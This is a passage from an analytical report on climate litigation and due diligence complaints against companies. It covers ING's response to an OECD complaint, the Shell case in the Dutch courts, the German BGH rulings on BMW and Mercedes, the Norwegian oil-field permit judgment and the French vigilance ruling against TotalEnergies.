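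The ING statement is therefore poor support for a claim that a bank contributes to climate change by lending to oil companies, or that it owes anyone a remedy.

### What ING changed

ING announced in September 2018, while the case was still open, that it would steer its lending towards the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. In what it calls the Terra approach, ING uses PACTA for high-emitting sectors and PCAF for mortgages, with each home's energy label as a proxy for its actual energy use.

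The first Terra report came out in September 2019, seven months before the agreed date. It covered power generation, cars, cement and property, but left fossil fuels, steel, shipping and aviation to a second report in October 2020. By the time the contact point published its evaluation on 25 November 2020, the position was as follows:

| What the groups criticised in 2017 | ING's position in November 2020 |
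|---|---|
| No disclosure of financed emissions | PACTA results for each sector, and PCAF figures for Dutch and German mortgages |
| No targets for financed emissions | An aim of well below 2 °C; most sector targets set for 2040 or 2050, with earlier ones for commercial property |
| Continued finance for coal | Exposure to coal for power generation to fall close to zero by 2025; no finance for new coal plants |
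| No policy to reduce oil and gas finance | An aim to cut finance for upstream oil and gas by 19% from 2019 levels by 2040 |

This was a considerable change in three years, but it did not match what the groups had asked for. They wanted a figure for ING's total emissions, which PACTA cannot supply, and targets based on 1.5 °C.

The biggest gap was in oil and gas. ING aimed to cut its upstream finance, which pays for finding and producing the fuel, by 19% over 21 years, or about 1% a year. The contact point mentioned this aim in a footnote for information only, because ING had announced it after the evaluation meeting in June. The contact point then closed the procedure, so it never assessed whether a 19% cut was enough.

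The groups doubted that PACTA was useful at all for oil and gas. They complained that ING's approach ignored companies that trade the fuels. ING replied that production drives the emissions, and that trading only changes who owns the fuel. The groups also objected that most of ING's loans to energy companies still went to fossil fuels, while its Dutch rival Rabobank had reached an even split. ING had left its own investments and its asset management out of Terra. It said it had concentrated on lending because its impact was greatest there. The groups also thought ING lagged behind other banks on shale gas, plastics, biomass and oil companies active in the Arctic.

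### The joint call for a 1.5 °C scenario

The mediation also brought the two sides together on one issue, the scenarios published by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Banks often use these scenarios to justify their lending, but the agency had none for 1.5 °C. ING said that it therefore lacked the data to measure its loans against that goal. The groups also objected that the agency's scenarios relied too heavily on capturing and storing carbon dioxide.

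The two sides agreed to ask the Dutch government to request two new scenarios from the IEA, one with carbon capture and one without. Each was to give a 66% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Wiebes declined in May 2019 because he considered an existing IEA scenario consistent with the Paris Agreement and saw no added value in a stricter one. The parties met government representatives that July, but the groups saw no concrete result.

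The IEA published its first 1.5 °C scenario in October 2020. Cohen Stuart told Alfsen that he did not know whether the joint call had helped, since many others were asking for the same thing. Institutional investors had made a similar request a month before the final statement.

### How much did the complaint achieve?

It is similarly hard to say how much of ING's own change came from the complaint. The timing suggests some influence, because ING announced its coal phase-out in December 2017, a month after the contact point accepted the case, and Terra came the next year. But ING had already restricted coal finance in 2015, and says it had been working since then with outside parties on a way to measure its portfolio. In December 2018, most of the Dutch financial sector promised to measure the climate impact of its loans and investments and to set Paris-aligned targets before 2022. The large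 Dutch banks had therefore already said they would set targets when the contact point told banks to put effort into doing so.

The complaint may still have made ING act faster or do more, and it gave the groups nearly two years of structured access to the bank. It also produced an official interpretation of the Guidelines that campaigners could quote to other banks. A court case would probably have cost the groups much more.

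Once the talks had ended, though, the contact point could only publish an evaluation and encourage ING to address the groups' remaining doubts. ING was free to decide how far to go. Milieudefensie later sued the bank, arguing that it still had not made the necessary changes to its climate policy.

### A different answer in Australia

Contact points do not have to agree with one another, and in December 2021 the Australian contact point decided a very similar complaint in the bank's favour. Friends of the Earth and three people whose property was lost or badly damaged in bushfires had complained about ANZ's disclosure, targets and scenario analysis. Although ANZ published financed emissions only for power generation and commercial buildings, the examiner, John Southalan, found its conduct consistent with the Guidelines. He reasoned that the Guidelines contained few specific expectations on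 climate, that due diligence is a continuing process, and that ANZ was improving.

Southalan also refused to treat the OECD's commentaries as part of the Guidelines, although the complainants in the ING case had relied on several of them. He warned that companies would have less reason to follow the Guidelines if each contact point added its own expectations.

The outcomes of the two cases are closer than Aristova and colleagues suggest by presenting them as competing views. The Dutch office asked for effort, and ANZ was making some, having set limits on coal finance and expecting to adopt targets for 2025 and 2030. ANZ would clearly have failed only the stronger version of the request in the ING complainants' press release. After the complaint, ANZ also greatly expanded its climate reporting and commitments, much as ING had done.

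The two offices differ more over what a bank should look for. The Australian National Contact Point gave two examples of clients that would clearly call for due diligence, a plant that neglects practical ways to cut its emissions and a fossil fuel producer that falls below best practice in limiting its own. Both examples concern emissions that better management could reduce. An oil company that ran its wells cleanly while producing more oil every year might therefore raise no concern, even though most of the emissions come from burning its products. The Dutch comparison with the Paris Agreement could cover that company, because it concerns the direction of the bank's lending as a whole.

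A government, an advisory body or OECD Watch can ask an OECD committee to clarify the Guidelines, including whether a contact point has interpreted them correctly (OECD, 2024). The 2023 edition has since added much of the climate wording that Southalan found missing.

Other complaints against financiers have added less to the precedents. In Poland, the insurance and banking group PZU agreed in 2019 to publish data on its own emissions, and to discuss climate change in relation to its clients' activities as well as its own. The British contact point rejected a complaint against the government's export finance agency in 2020, partly because the agency was not a multinational company. Campaigners also complained about three Japanese banks that financed coal plants in Vietnam. These complaints contained some of the most detailed human rights arguments in any climate case, but concentrated on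 local air pollution, whose victims are much easier to identify than those of climate change.

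## What did the Dutch courts decide about Shell?

On 26 May 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by the end of 2030. No national contact point can issue such an order. On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal quashed the order, including the 45% target, although it agreed that Shell has a legal duty to help limit climate change. Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, which has yet to rule.

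### How the district court arrived at 45%

When Milieudefensie and six allied groups sued in April 2019, no Dutch statute capped Shell's total emissions. They relied instead on the duty of care, which rests on article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the groups drew the content of this open standard from sources including earlier cases about people who create dangers, the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, climate science and the European Convention on Human Rights.

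A precedent against the Dutch state soon helped the claimants in the Shell case. In December 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the Urgenda foundation, requiring the state to cut national greenhouse gas emissions by 25% by the end of 2020. The judges held that the rights to life and to private and family life, in articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, oblige the state to do its part against climate change even though the problem is global.

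Those rights bind governments, so the district court could not apply them to Shell directly. It used them, together with the UN Guiding Principles, to interpret the duty of care (summarised in the appeal judgment, The Hague Court of Appeal, 2024). Because the Guiding Principles also cover harm to which a company is only directly linked, the district court extended Shell's responsibility to the emissions of customers who burn its fuel.

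The order covered scopes 1, 2 and 3, but it was strictest about the Shell group's own emissions, for which Shell had to achieve the required reduction. For the emissions of its suppliers and customers, Shell had a "significant best-efforts obligation", meaning it had to make serious efforts to reduce them but did not have to guarantee the result. Shell could choose how to comply, for instance by not investing in new oil and gas fields or by changing the mix of energy it sold.

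The percentage came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. The district court applied this worldwide average to one company, and the appeal court later overturned the order for that reason.

### Why Shell has a duty at all

The Court of Appeal first had to decide whose interests the groups could defend. The district court had refused to hear claims on behalf of the world's population but accepted them for present and future residents of the Netherlands. The appeal judges agreed, because the country is small enough for climate change to affect its residents in largely similar ways. The groups therefore did not have to prove that a flood would reach a particular house, which Lliuya had failed to prove in the RWE case.

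The Court of Appeal looked for objective evidence of what the duty of care requires, such as legislation, fundamental rights, earlier judgments and expert reports. Dutch judges often assess hazards with a set of criteria named after a 1965 case about an open cellar hatch. The court did not use them because it thought worldwide climate change was not fully comparable with the dangers they were made for.

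The court found that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right. It cited the Urgenda ruling and a 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in favour of an association of older Swiss women, as well as decisions from Pakistan, Colombia, Brazil, India and the US state of Montana. It also held that human rights, though addressed mainly to states, can help to define what private parties owe one another, which lawyers call indirect horizontal effect.

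The judges based the link to companies on the UN Guiding Principles and the 2011 edition of the OECD Guidelines, both of which Shell had endorsed. The judges also cited voluntary initiatives such as Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that asks companies to halve emissions within the decade.

How much a company must do about a danger depends partly on how severe the danger is, how much the company contributed to it and how much it can do to help combat it. The judges called climate change the greatest issue of our time. They expected more of Shell than of most companies because it has been a major fossil fuel company for over a century. They concluded that companies like Shell, which "contribute significantly to the climate problem" and have the power to help combat it, must limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it.

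"Contribute" has its everyday meaning in that sentence. The judges did not work through the OECD's test for a substantial contribution, or say whether to compare Shell's emissions with the world's or with those of other companies. Their emphasis on Shell's prominence in its market suggests the second comparison. Milieudefensie prefers to compare Shell with countries, and says that only China, the United States, India and Russia emit more. That ranking makes the argument look stronger than it is, because most of Shell's total comes from fuel that its customers burn, and the national totals already include those emissions.

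### Do existing climate rules already cover it?

Shell's main objection of principle was that only legislators can weigh the competing interests in the energy transition. The foundation Milieu en Mens, which joined the appeal on Shell's side, agreed, arguing that a democratic climate policy can account for ordinary citizens' needs, including affordable energy, and that judges should check only whether the legislature has stayed within the law.

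The European Union had also passed many climate laws since 2021. Its emissions trading system puts a shrinking cap on the combined emissions of power stations, heavy industry and aviation, and requires companies to surrender an allowance for each tonne they emit. A second system will cover fuel for road transport and buildings. Two directives, as they stood in 2024, required large companies to report their emissions and adopt plans compatible with 1.5 °C. None of these laws set a percentage cut for an individual company. Shell pointed out that the drafters of one directive had considered compulsory absolute targets and left them out.

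The Court of Appeal accepted this description of the law but rejected Shell's conclusion. Neither the European nor the Dutch legislature had said that companies need only follow the existing rules, and governments had stressed that companies have a duty of their own. Milieudefensie estimated that one set of those rules, the EU emissions trading system, covered only 7.6% of Shell's worldwide emissions across the three scopes.

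The rules still affect what the duty requires. The judges noted, for example, that a fixed 45% cut in Shell's European emissions would fit badly with a trading system that deliberately lets companies choose between cutting emissions and buying allowances. They would have had to take this into account if they had set a percentage.

### No threatened breach on scope 1 and 2

The claim about emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys failed on the facts. A Dutch court can issue an order against a future breach only if one is threatened. Shell already had a target of halving these emissions between 2016 and 2030, which Milieudefensie acknowledged was equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019. By the end of 2023, Shell had cut them by 31% from 2016.

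Milieudefensie replied that Shell had changed its policy before. The judges did not think this made Shell likely to miss its target, given its concrete plans and the progress it had made. A company with a weaker target, or none, could not have used the same defence.

But scopes 1 and 2 make up only about 5% of Shell's emissions, by Milieudefensie's figures. The case was mostly about the rest.

### Why the judges could not fix a percentage for scope 3

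The Court of Appeal accepted the scientific consensus that the world should cut net emissions by 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. It did not accept that every company must therefore cut its own emissions by 45%, because that figure is a global average, with some sectors and countries cutting more and others less.

The judges illustrated the problem with a customer that switches from another supplier's coal to Shell's gas. Shell's scope 3 emissions rise, but the world's emissions may fall, because burning gas does less damage to the climate than burning coal. Shell sells no coal, so its products do not match the world's fuel mix. Its customers are not typical either. By its own account, half its reported scope 3 emissions come from transport and a quarter from buildings. In an IEA scenario from 2023, electricity emissions fall by almost half between 2022 and 2030, but transport emissions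 fall by only about 25%.

Nobody has agreed how to divide the worldwide cut among companies, so Milieudefensie argued that the same percentage should apply to all of them. Otherwise, it said, the cuts would not add up. The argument has some force, because every company can say that others should go first. But an equal percentage is only one of the disputed ways of dividing the carbon budget. Even Race to Zero asks each member for a "fair share" of the worldwide cut, which may be more or less than the average.

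The parties also discussed a narrower standard, based only on what has to happen to oil and gas. The evidence included scenarios from the IEA, a report by the UN Environment Programme, projections for the EU's own climate package and a study by the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group. They gave very different cuts by 2030:

| Source | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
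| IEA net-zero scenario, 2023 update | 28% | 23% |
| UN Environment Programme, 2021, as calculated by Milieudefensie | 36% | 28% |
| EU climate package, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |
| Tyndall Centre, 2022, for the richest producing countries | 74% for oil and gas together | |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some describe production and others emissions, and they cover different parts of the world. The judges thought the figures diverged too much to support an order against one company. They could have adopted the IEA's percentages, which came from neither party's experts. But the agency never meant its scenario as a legal standard, and it had changed the numbers within two years.

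This reasoning is weakest on the lower figures that Milieudefensie claimed in the alternative, 35% and 25%. Milieudefensie had recalculated the experts' estimates from a common starting year, and the results ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas, all above 25%. In the Urgenda case, the Supreme Court had treated the bottom of a 25% to 40% range as the least the state must do. The Court of Appeal could perhaps have done the same.

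There are reasons why it did not. Shell disputed the recalculated figures, and several other estimates were below 25%. In Urgenda, the minimum matched what the state considered necessary in later years, whereas Shell had never accepted such a figure for its customers' absolute emissions. The example of coal and gas is also an argument against setting any fixed percentage for one supplier, even a low one.

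Milieudefensie also could not rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a danger does not justify inaction. The uncertainty was about how much Shell should cut emissions, not about whether carbon dioxide is dangerous, and the judges refused to resolve it against a private company.

### Would the order have cut emissions?

After rejecting the scope 3 claim, the Court of Appeal still considered Shell's argument that the order would not work.

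Shell said that it had no control over what its customers burned. The judges called this too simple. Shell had set its own scope 3 targets, which would make little sense if it had no influence. A duty to reduce those emissions would also concern Shell's own conduct, so it would not make Shell liable for what its customers did.

Shell did better with an argument about supply. Only about a third of its reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself, and the rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. The district court had let Shell choose how to comply, and Milieudefensie had not appealed against that. Shell could therefore have met the target by reselling less fuel, while the producers sold the same barrels to the same customers through another trader.

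An economist hired by Shell compared this with the 2001 collapse of Enron, a large energy trader, which disrupted the oil spot market for only a few months. Milieudefensie replied that Shell would be much harder to replace because it also owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals and finances independent producers. The judges disagreed and reasoned that Shell could sell less fuel and still rent out its ships and tanks to whoever took over the sales. They also found it too speculative to claim that an order would deter other investors from fossil fuels.

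Dutch law requires claimants to have a sufficient interest in what they ask for. An order that Shell could obey without reducing the world's emissions would not help the residents whom Milieudefensie represented, so the groups had no such interest.

The judges agreed with the district court that any reduction in greenhouse gases helps, and they accepted that a limit on production may reduce emissions. They found only that Milieudefensie had not shown that limiting one company's sales would reduce emissions.

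### New fields and the second lawsuit

The Court of Appeal was more critical of Shell's investment plans than the outcome suggests. Shell planned to keep its oil production steady until 2030 and to sell 20–30% more liquefied natural gas. It expected to spend around $100 billion on finding and producing oil and gas between 2023 and 2030, and more than half of the later spending was to go to fields not yet in production.

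New oil and gas fields can cause carbon lock-in. Once a company has paid for wells and pipelines, running them is cheap, so it has an incentive to use them for decades and can undercut cleaner energy. Shell did not dispute that this could happen. The judges thought it plausible that the Paris goals require limits on the supply of fossil fuels as well as on demand. They said that oil companies should consider how new fields affect the energy transition, and that Shell's plans "may be at odds with this". But the groups suing Shell had asked only for a percentage cut in emissions, so the judges did not decide whether the plans were unlawful.

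Milieudefensie takes up this point in its second suit, filed in April 2026. It wants Shell to stop drilling new fields and to cut its emissions step by step between 2030 and 2050. According to Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*, Milieudefensie says that Shell has an interest in 700 undeveloped fields, and the group brought the case because Shell told investors in March 2025 that it would continue to expand. Loyens & Loeff see the suit as part of a wider move from abstract targets to demands for specific conduct.

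A ban on new fields would avoid two of the problems that defeated the first claim. The court would not have to set a percentage for emissions cuts, and Shell could not comply by reselling less of other companies' oil. The groups can also cite the IEA's 2023 net-zero scenario, which needs no new oil and gas projects with long lead times. But the IEA has called that scenario "a path, not the path", and the Court of Appeal has already declined to make the agency's figures legally binding. Milieudefensie would also have to show that other producers would not open new fields instead.

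Shell answers that the claim ignores the role oil and gas will play for decades and repeats arguments that the Court of Appeal rejected in 2024. The charge of repetition is fair for the demand for cuts after 2030, which again needs a source for its numbers, but less fair for the demand about new fields, because the judges expressly left that question open.

### The arguments before the Supreme Court

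The first case reached the Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. The court checks whether the Court of Appeal applied the law correctly and explained its findings adequately (Insurance Journal, 2026). Because the Supreme Court takes no new evidence, Milieudefensie cannot submit better figures for oil and gas and has to show that the appeal judges set too high a standard for the figures they had.

Milieudefensie argues that a duty without a target commits Shell to too little, and that the law already provides enough basis to determine a percentage. In its oral pleading, it told the judges that they faced two opposite views of Shell's role in society, one in which Shell has climate obligations of its own and one in which it may wait for governments and customers to act.

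Shell says the appeal ruling was right for the Netherlands, for energy security and for the global energy transition. It agrees that climate change requires urgent action but considers a court-ordered target ineffective and counterproductive (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). A lawyer for the foundation Milieu en Mens told the court that Montesquieu had not meant the separation of powers to work this way. Bergkamp, who assisted the foundation in the case, recounts the remark and defends the same view in *Milieudefensie heeft ongelijk* (2026).

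Both sides filed their last written submissions on 17 July. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) accuses Shell of contradicting itself. Shell warns that an order would endanger energy supplies, possibly even fuel for the armed forces, but it also says that other companies would supply whatever it stopped selling. The two claims are in tension. Shell could reconcile them by arguing that shortages would come first and replacement later, but the Enron example suggests that any shortage would be brief.

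Milieudefensie also pointed to the judgment against TotalEnergies three weeks earlier. The French judges had rejected the company's arguments that it had no influence over the emissions from its products and that a climate obligation would achieve nothing. The judgment helps Milieudefensie defend the duty, but is much less help in arguing for a specific reduction figure, since the same judges refused to set TotalEnergies a reduction target.

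Next, the advocate general, an independent adviser, will give the Supreme Court a non-binding opinion. Milieudefensie expected it by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December, and Chambers thought it might be delayed until the first quarter of 2027. Forecasts for the ruling range from early 2027 to the third quarter of that year. The case may continue after the ruling, because the Supreme Court can quash the appeal judgment and send the case to another court of appeal.

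### Germany's highest civil court says no

While the Dutch case was pending, the German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) dismissed similar suits against BMW and Mercedes-Benz on 23 March 2026. Three directors of the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe wanted the carmakers to stop selling cars with combustion engines worldwide after October 2030, unless the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They also wanted the Mercedes cars sold from the start of 2022 until then to emit no more than 516 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in use.

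The directors argued that the carmakers were using up too much of the remaining carbon budget, so the state would later have to pass drastic laws restricting how people travel, heat their homes and communicate. They said those laws would infringe their general right of personality, which protects a person's freedom to shape their own life. They did not claim that heat or floods would harm them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had accepted a comparable argument against the legislature in 2021, when it held that climate law must not push too much of the burden of cutting emissions into the future.

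In the Mercedes judgment, the BGH (2026) held that this argument works only against someone who is bound by a carbon budget. Germany as a whole has one, but parliament has not divided it among the federal states or sectors of the economy, let alone companies, so Mercedes has no budget of its own to exceed.

The directors also argued that Mercedes, as a large emitter, had a duty of care that went beyond the regulations. The BGH accepted that a company can obey every regulation and still be careless. But it reasoned that a court would undermine the legislature's decision if it demanded more when a rule targets precisely the danger at issue and the case is not unusual. The EU already limits the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and at the time of the judgment its rules banned new combustion cars from 2035. The EU legislature had adopted these rules expressly to meet the Paris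 goals, and Mercedes complied with them.

The BGH reasoned that only legislation offers a suitable framework for balancing climate protection against other interests and for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. A civil trial involves two private parties and can establish only a limited range of facts. The judges also refused to order Mercedes to draw up a plan for reaching net zero, because German law contained no such duty. They found some of the directors' other demands too vague to enforce, since Mercedes could not have been sure of meeting them even if it had stopped selling combustion cars at once.

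Critics dispute the reliance on the EU rules. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, points out that the rules limit emissions relative to the number of cars sold and set no absolute cap, so a manufacturer that sells more cars may emit more in total. It concludes that the rules cannot have been meant to define all of a carmaker's obligations. This is a good objection to the rules for the period before 2035, but the ban on new combustion cars from that year is harder to describe as a relative limit.

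### How far apart are the two courts?

The Dutch and German courts reached the same outcome, and both refused to derive one company's limit from a global or national total. The BGH cited the Hague judgment on this point. But the BGH found compliance sufficient, whereas the Court of Appeal found that Shell must do more than the regulations require, though nobody can say how much.

Part of that difference comes from the rules. EU law directly regulates the sale of combustion cars and gave a date for ending it. It also puts a price on some of the emissions from Shell's fuel, but the Court of Appeal found nothing in it that sets how much oil and gas Shell may sell. A judge could therefore apply the German test to an oil company and still find room for a further duty. The harm was different too, since the Dutch groups sought protection from climate change itself and the Germans from future climate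 laws. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026), the German claim is hard to copy elsewhere, but the judges' restraint is remarkable. The law firm Linklaters also thinks that differently constructed claims remain possible.

The BGH's judgments do not bind the Dutch Supreme Court, but they may carry weight there because they were the first final decisions by a top European civil court on whether private law requires companies to cut emissions, as Chambers notes.

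Dutch judges remain much more willing to give orders to the state than to companies. According to Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026), the Hague Court of Appeal told the government on 24 November 2026, in a case brought by Greenpeace, to press ahead with binding national climate targets consistent with the Paris Agreement. Politicians would still write these targets, which would answer part of the complaint that judges are taking over climate policy. But a national target does not show what Shell's share should be unless the legislature also divides that target among companies.

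A legislature can also exclude such claims. In 2024 the Court of Appeal observed that Shell had not named any country where lawmakers had exhaustively settled companies' climate obligations. New Zealand has since passed the first national law to comprehensively rule out civil liability for harm caused by contributing to climate change, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The law, the Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Act, has been in force since 24 August 2026.

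## What does French vigilance law require of a company that adds to a global risk?

In 2017, France's parliament went in the opposite direction from New Zealand's by turning due diligence from a recommendation into a legal duty for the country's largest companies. On 25 June 2026, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, the city's main civil court, ruled against TotalEnergies in the first judgment on the merits to apply this duty of vigilance to climate change. TotalEnergies has appealed.

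### The duty and the plan

The law applies to companies based in France that, together with their subsidiaries, employ at least 5,000 people in the country or 10,000 worldwide for two financial years in a row. The vigilance plan must set out reasonable measures to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, and it has five parts:

1. a risk map, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
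2. procedures for regularly checking subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers against the map;
3. suitable action to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm;
4. a system for reporting risks, which the company sets up in consultation with its trade unions;
5. a way of monitoring whether the measures work.

Most of this matches the OECD's six steps. The main omission is remedy, which a separate article leaves to the ordinary rules of civil liability.

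A company's plan must cover its own activities and those of the companies it controls. It must also cover the activities of subcontractors and suppliers with which the company has an established commercial relationship, when those activities are part of that relationship. The law does not mention customers. This omission matters little for a clothing brand, because the danger lies mainly in its suppliers' factories, but it matters a great deal for an oil company.

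Before going to court, a claimant must send the company a formal notice giving it three months to comply. After that, anyone with a legitimate interest can ask for an injunction, and the judges may add a financial penalty for each day of delay. Since a December 2021 reform, only the Paris court can hear these cases. The duty is an obligation of means, so a company must take reasonable steps to prevent harm but does not have to guarantee that none occurs.

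### How the case reached judgment

TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. That October, campaign groups and local authorities wrote to the company to complain that the plan left out climate change. The company replied that the law did not cover climate change, but it included scope 1 and 2 emissions in its next plan. The groups sent a formal notice in June 2019 and sued in January 2020.

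The parties then spent years on preliminary questions. TotalEnergies first argued that a commercial court should hear the case, and lost twice, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TotalEnergies lawsuit (re climate change, France)*. In July 2023 a judge in Paris dismissed the claims as inadmissible. The Court of Appeal revived the case in June 2024, but the only remaining claimants were one local authority, the City of Paris, and four campaign groups, including Notre Affaire à Tous and Sherpa.

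Shortly before the trial in February 2026, the public prosecutor joined the case to give an opinion on the law. The prosecutor sided with TotalEnergies on the main question, arguing that the duty of vigilance does not cover climate change.

### Can a risk be too global for the law?

TotalEnergies said that parliament had passed the law in response to the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment workshops, which killed more than a thousand people. The company inferred from this that the law covers specific risks that a business can prevent and control. It argued that no single company can stop global warming and that the Paris Agreement gives that task to states. It added that companies already had to report on climate change under separate rules.

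The law does not define "environment", so the judges consulted the parliamentary record. Lawmakers had mentioned Rana Plaza as an example, but their reports described the law's scope as very broad. In 2016 Dominique Potier, the member of parliament responsible for the bill, said the bill set limits in the name of human life and "our planetary ecosystem", and referred to the Paris climate conference. Lawmakers had also modelled the bill on the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, whose 2011 edition already covered greenhouse gas emissions. This history is good evidence that parliament meant "environment" broadly, but weaker evidence that it intended to regulate emissions.

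In the passage that matters most for other diffuse risks, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris said that companies are not responsible for the whole danger but must act preventively, and "according to their own situation", on what their own activities add to it. A company therefore can't escape the duty by showing that millions of others add to the same danger or that it could not remove the danger alone.

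The judges did not say how large a contribution has to be to count. TotalEnergies did not dispute that its emissions add to global warming, and the judges did not apply the OECD's exclusion of minor or trivial contributions. French law excludes some small contributors by exempting companies with few employees, but headcount is a poor guide to emissions. A large chain of shops may have to publish a vigilance plan while an oil trader with a few hundred staff does not.

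The judges also cited the advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave on 23 July 2025. According to that opinion, treaties, human rights law and customary international law require states to protect the climate. States must use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction from significantly harming it. The Paris judges used the opinion, along with the European Court of Human Rights' judgment for the older Swiss women, to show that climate change seriously threatens human rights. Vigilance plans have to cover such threats. The opinion is about states, and the judges did not treat it as binding on TotalEnergies.

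The opinion also weakens the argument that climate change is a matter for states. One way a state can act is to regulate its companies, as France did in 2017.

The judges held that the duty to publish information under the reporting rules does not replace a duty to prevent harm. They also noted that most of the companies covered, including TotalEnergies, already discussed climate risks in their vigilance plans. This second point is less convincing, because TotalEnergies said it had done so only for transparency. If judges treat voluntary disclosure as a sign of a legal duty, companies may disclose less.

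### Do customers' emissions "result" from the company's activities?

TotalEnergies reported 34 million tonnes (Mt) of scope 1 and 2 emissions for 2024, and 342 Mt of scope 3 emissions, which it expected to rise and then level off at around 400 Mt by 2030. Nobody disputed that its measures for scope 1 and 2 were in line with the EU's 2030 climate package and the IEA's net-zero scenario. But its plan contained no measures for scope 3, and its goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 excluded those emissions.

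The company argued that these emissions came from its customers, whom it did not control and whom the law did not mention. It also argued that the emissions were already someone else's scope 1 emissions, so counting them again would not remove any carbon dioxide from the air.

The law covers harm "resulting from" a company's activities. To decide whether customers' emissions counted, the judges asked how strong the causal link was between producing oil and gas and the emissions from burning them, and whether TotalEnergies could influence those emissions.

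The judges found the link very strong, because someone will inevitably burn any oil that reaches the market. The customer decides when and where to burn it, but the effect on the climate is the same. The judges cited *Finch*, a 2024 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court considered the combustion emissions of an oil project in Surrey. That court held that these emissions were entirely within the control of the site's operators: "If no oil is extracted, no combustion emissions will occur."

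To assess TotalEnergies' influence over its scope 3 emissions, the judges relied largely on the company's own statements. TotalEnergies had calculated these emissions since 2016, and reducing them was part of its published strategy. It acknowledged that it could affect its customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sold. The judges did not see a problem with other companies counting the same emissions, citing the GHG Protocol's explanation that overlapping accounts allow several companies to act on the same emissions at once.

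The judges treated the emissions from customers burning TotalEnergies' fuel as a consequence of the group's own production. They therefore did not have to add customers to the list in the law, and it did not matter that the company has no control over them.

The causal link is the more demanding of the test's two parts. Almost every manufacturer has some influence over how much harm its products do, if only through their design, but few products cause harm as predictably as fuel does. Even for an oil company, the reasoning is stronger for oil it extracts than for oil it resells. If TotalEnergies leaves its own oil in the ground, nobody can burn it, but if it stops reselling another producer's oil, the producer may find another trader, as the Hague judges concluded in the Shell case. The Paris judges did not distinguish between the two, and they did not have to consider a bank, which neither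 extracts nor sells fuel.

### Combustion emissions and state permits

*Finch* was about what a public authority must assess before it approves an oil project. The Paris judges also cited *Greenpeace Nordic*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment of 28 October 2025, for the link between extracting oil and burning it. Under that judgment, states must assess a project's combustion emissions before approving it, even if the fuel will be exported. Norway nevertheless won the case, which concerned exploration licences in the Barents Sea.

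On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled against the government, finding the approvals of three North Sea developments, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, invalid. The impact assessments before those approvals had covered only the emissions from building and running the fields. According to the court's summary, Høyesterett's *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), all eleven judges agreed that EU rules on environmental assessment, which Norway has adopted, also require assessing the emissions from burning the oil and gas and their effect on global warming.

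The judges split six to five on whether the government could look at each development alone. The five dissenters thought the ministry had corrected its mistake by examining the combustion emissions later, when it decided not to withdraw its approvals. The majority disagreed because the ministry had not considered these emissions together with those from all the other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian continental shelf. This requirement matters for a diffuse risk because almost any single field's emissions look negligible next to the world's.

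The judges gave the campaigners only part of what they wanted. The government must consider whether a project is compatible with Norway's national and international climate obligations, but it need not compare the emissions with the remaining carbon budget or describe the specific damage that the extra warming would do. The legal scholar Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, finds that the judgment both advances and sets back the EU rules' aim of transparent and accountable decisions.

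The practical effect may also be modest. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Breidablikk and Tyrving are already producing, that Yggdrasil should start in 2027, and that the ruling does not require any of them to stop. The oil companies were not parties to the Supreme Court case, so their permits do not lapse automatically. The ministry has to reassess the projects, but it could approve them again after counting the emissions properly.

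These permit cases support the Paris judgment on the facts, because they confirm the link between extracting oil and burning it. They help less on the law, because a government that must assess an effect before deciding can still accept that effect, whereas the French law requires a company to take measures against it.

### What TotalEnergies has to do

The claimants wanted specific cuts based on a scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or failing that on the IEA's net-zero scenario. They got much less:

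| What the claimants asked for | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Scope 3 emissions in the risk map | Ordered, within six months |
| A detailed list of the resulting risks, such as heat, drought and floods | Left to the company |
| Measures to deal with scope 3 emissions | Ordered, but the company chooses them |
| Cuts by 2030, from 2010 levels, of 37% for oil and 25% for gas | No power to set a target under the vigilance law |
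| An end to new oil and gas projects without a final investment decision | No power to order specific measures under the vigilance law |
| A penalty of 0.01% of average annual turnover for each day of delay | None |
| The same cuts and halt to new projects under the Civil Code's rules on ecological damage | Postponed |

The judges found that parliament had deliberately left the choice of measures to companies, which should develop them together with the people concerned. A court may check that the measures are reasonable, concrete, coherent and suited to the risk map, and that the company carries them out, but it may not write the plan itself. The judges called 1.5 °C an important reference, but said it was a goal set by the parties to the Paris Agreement.

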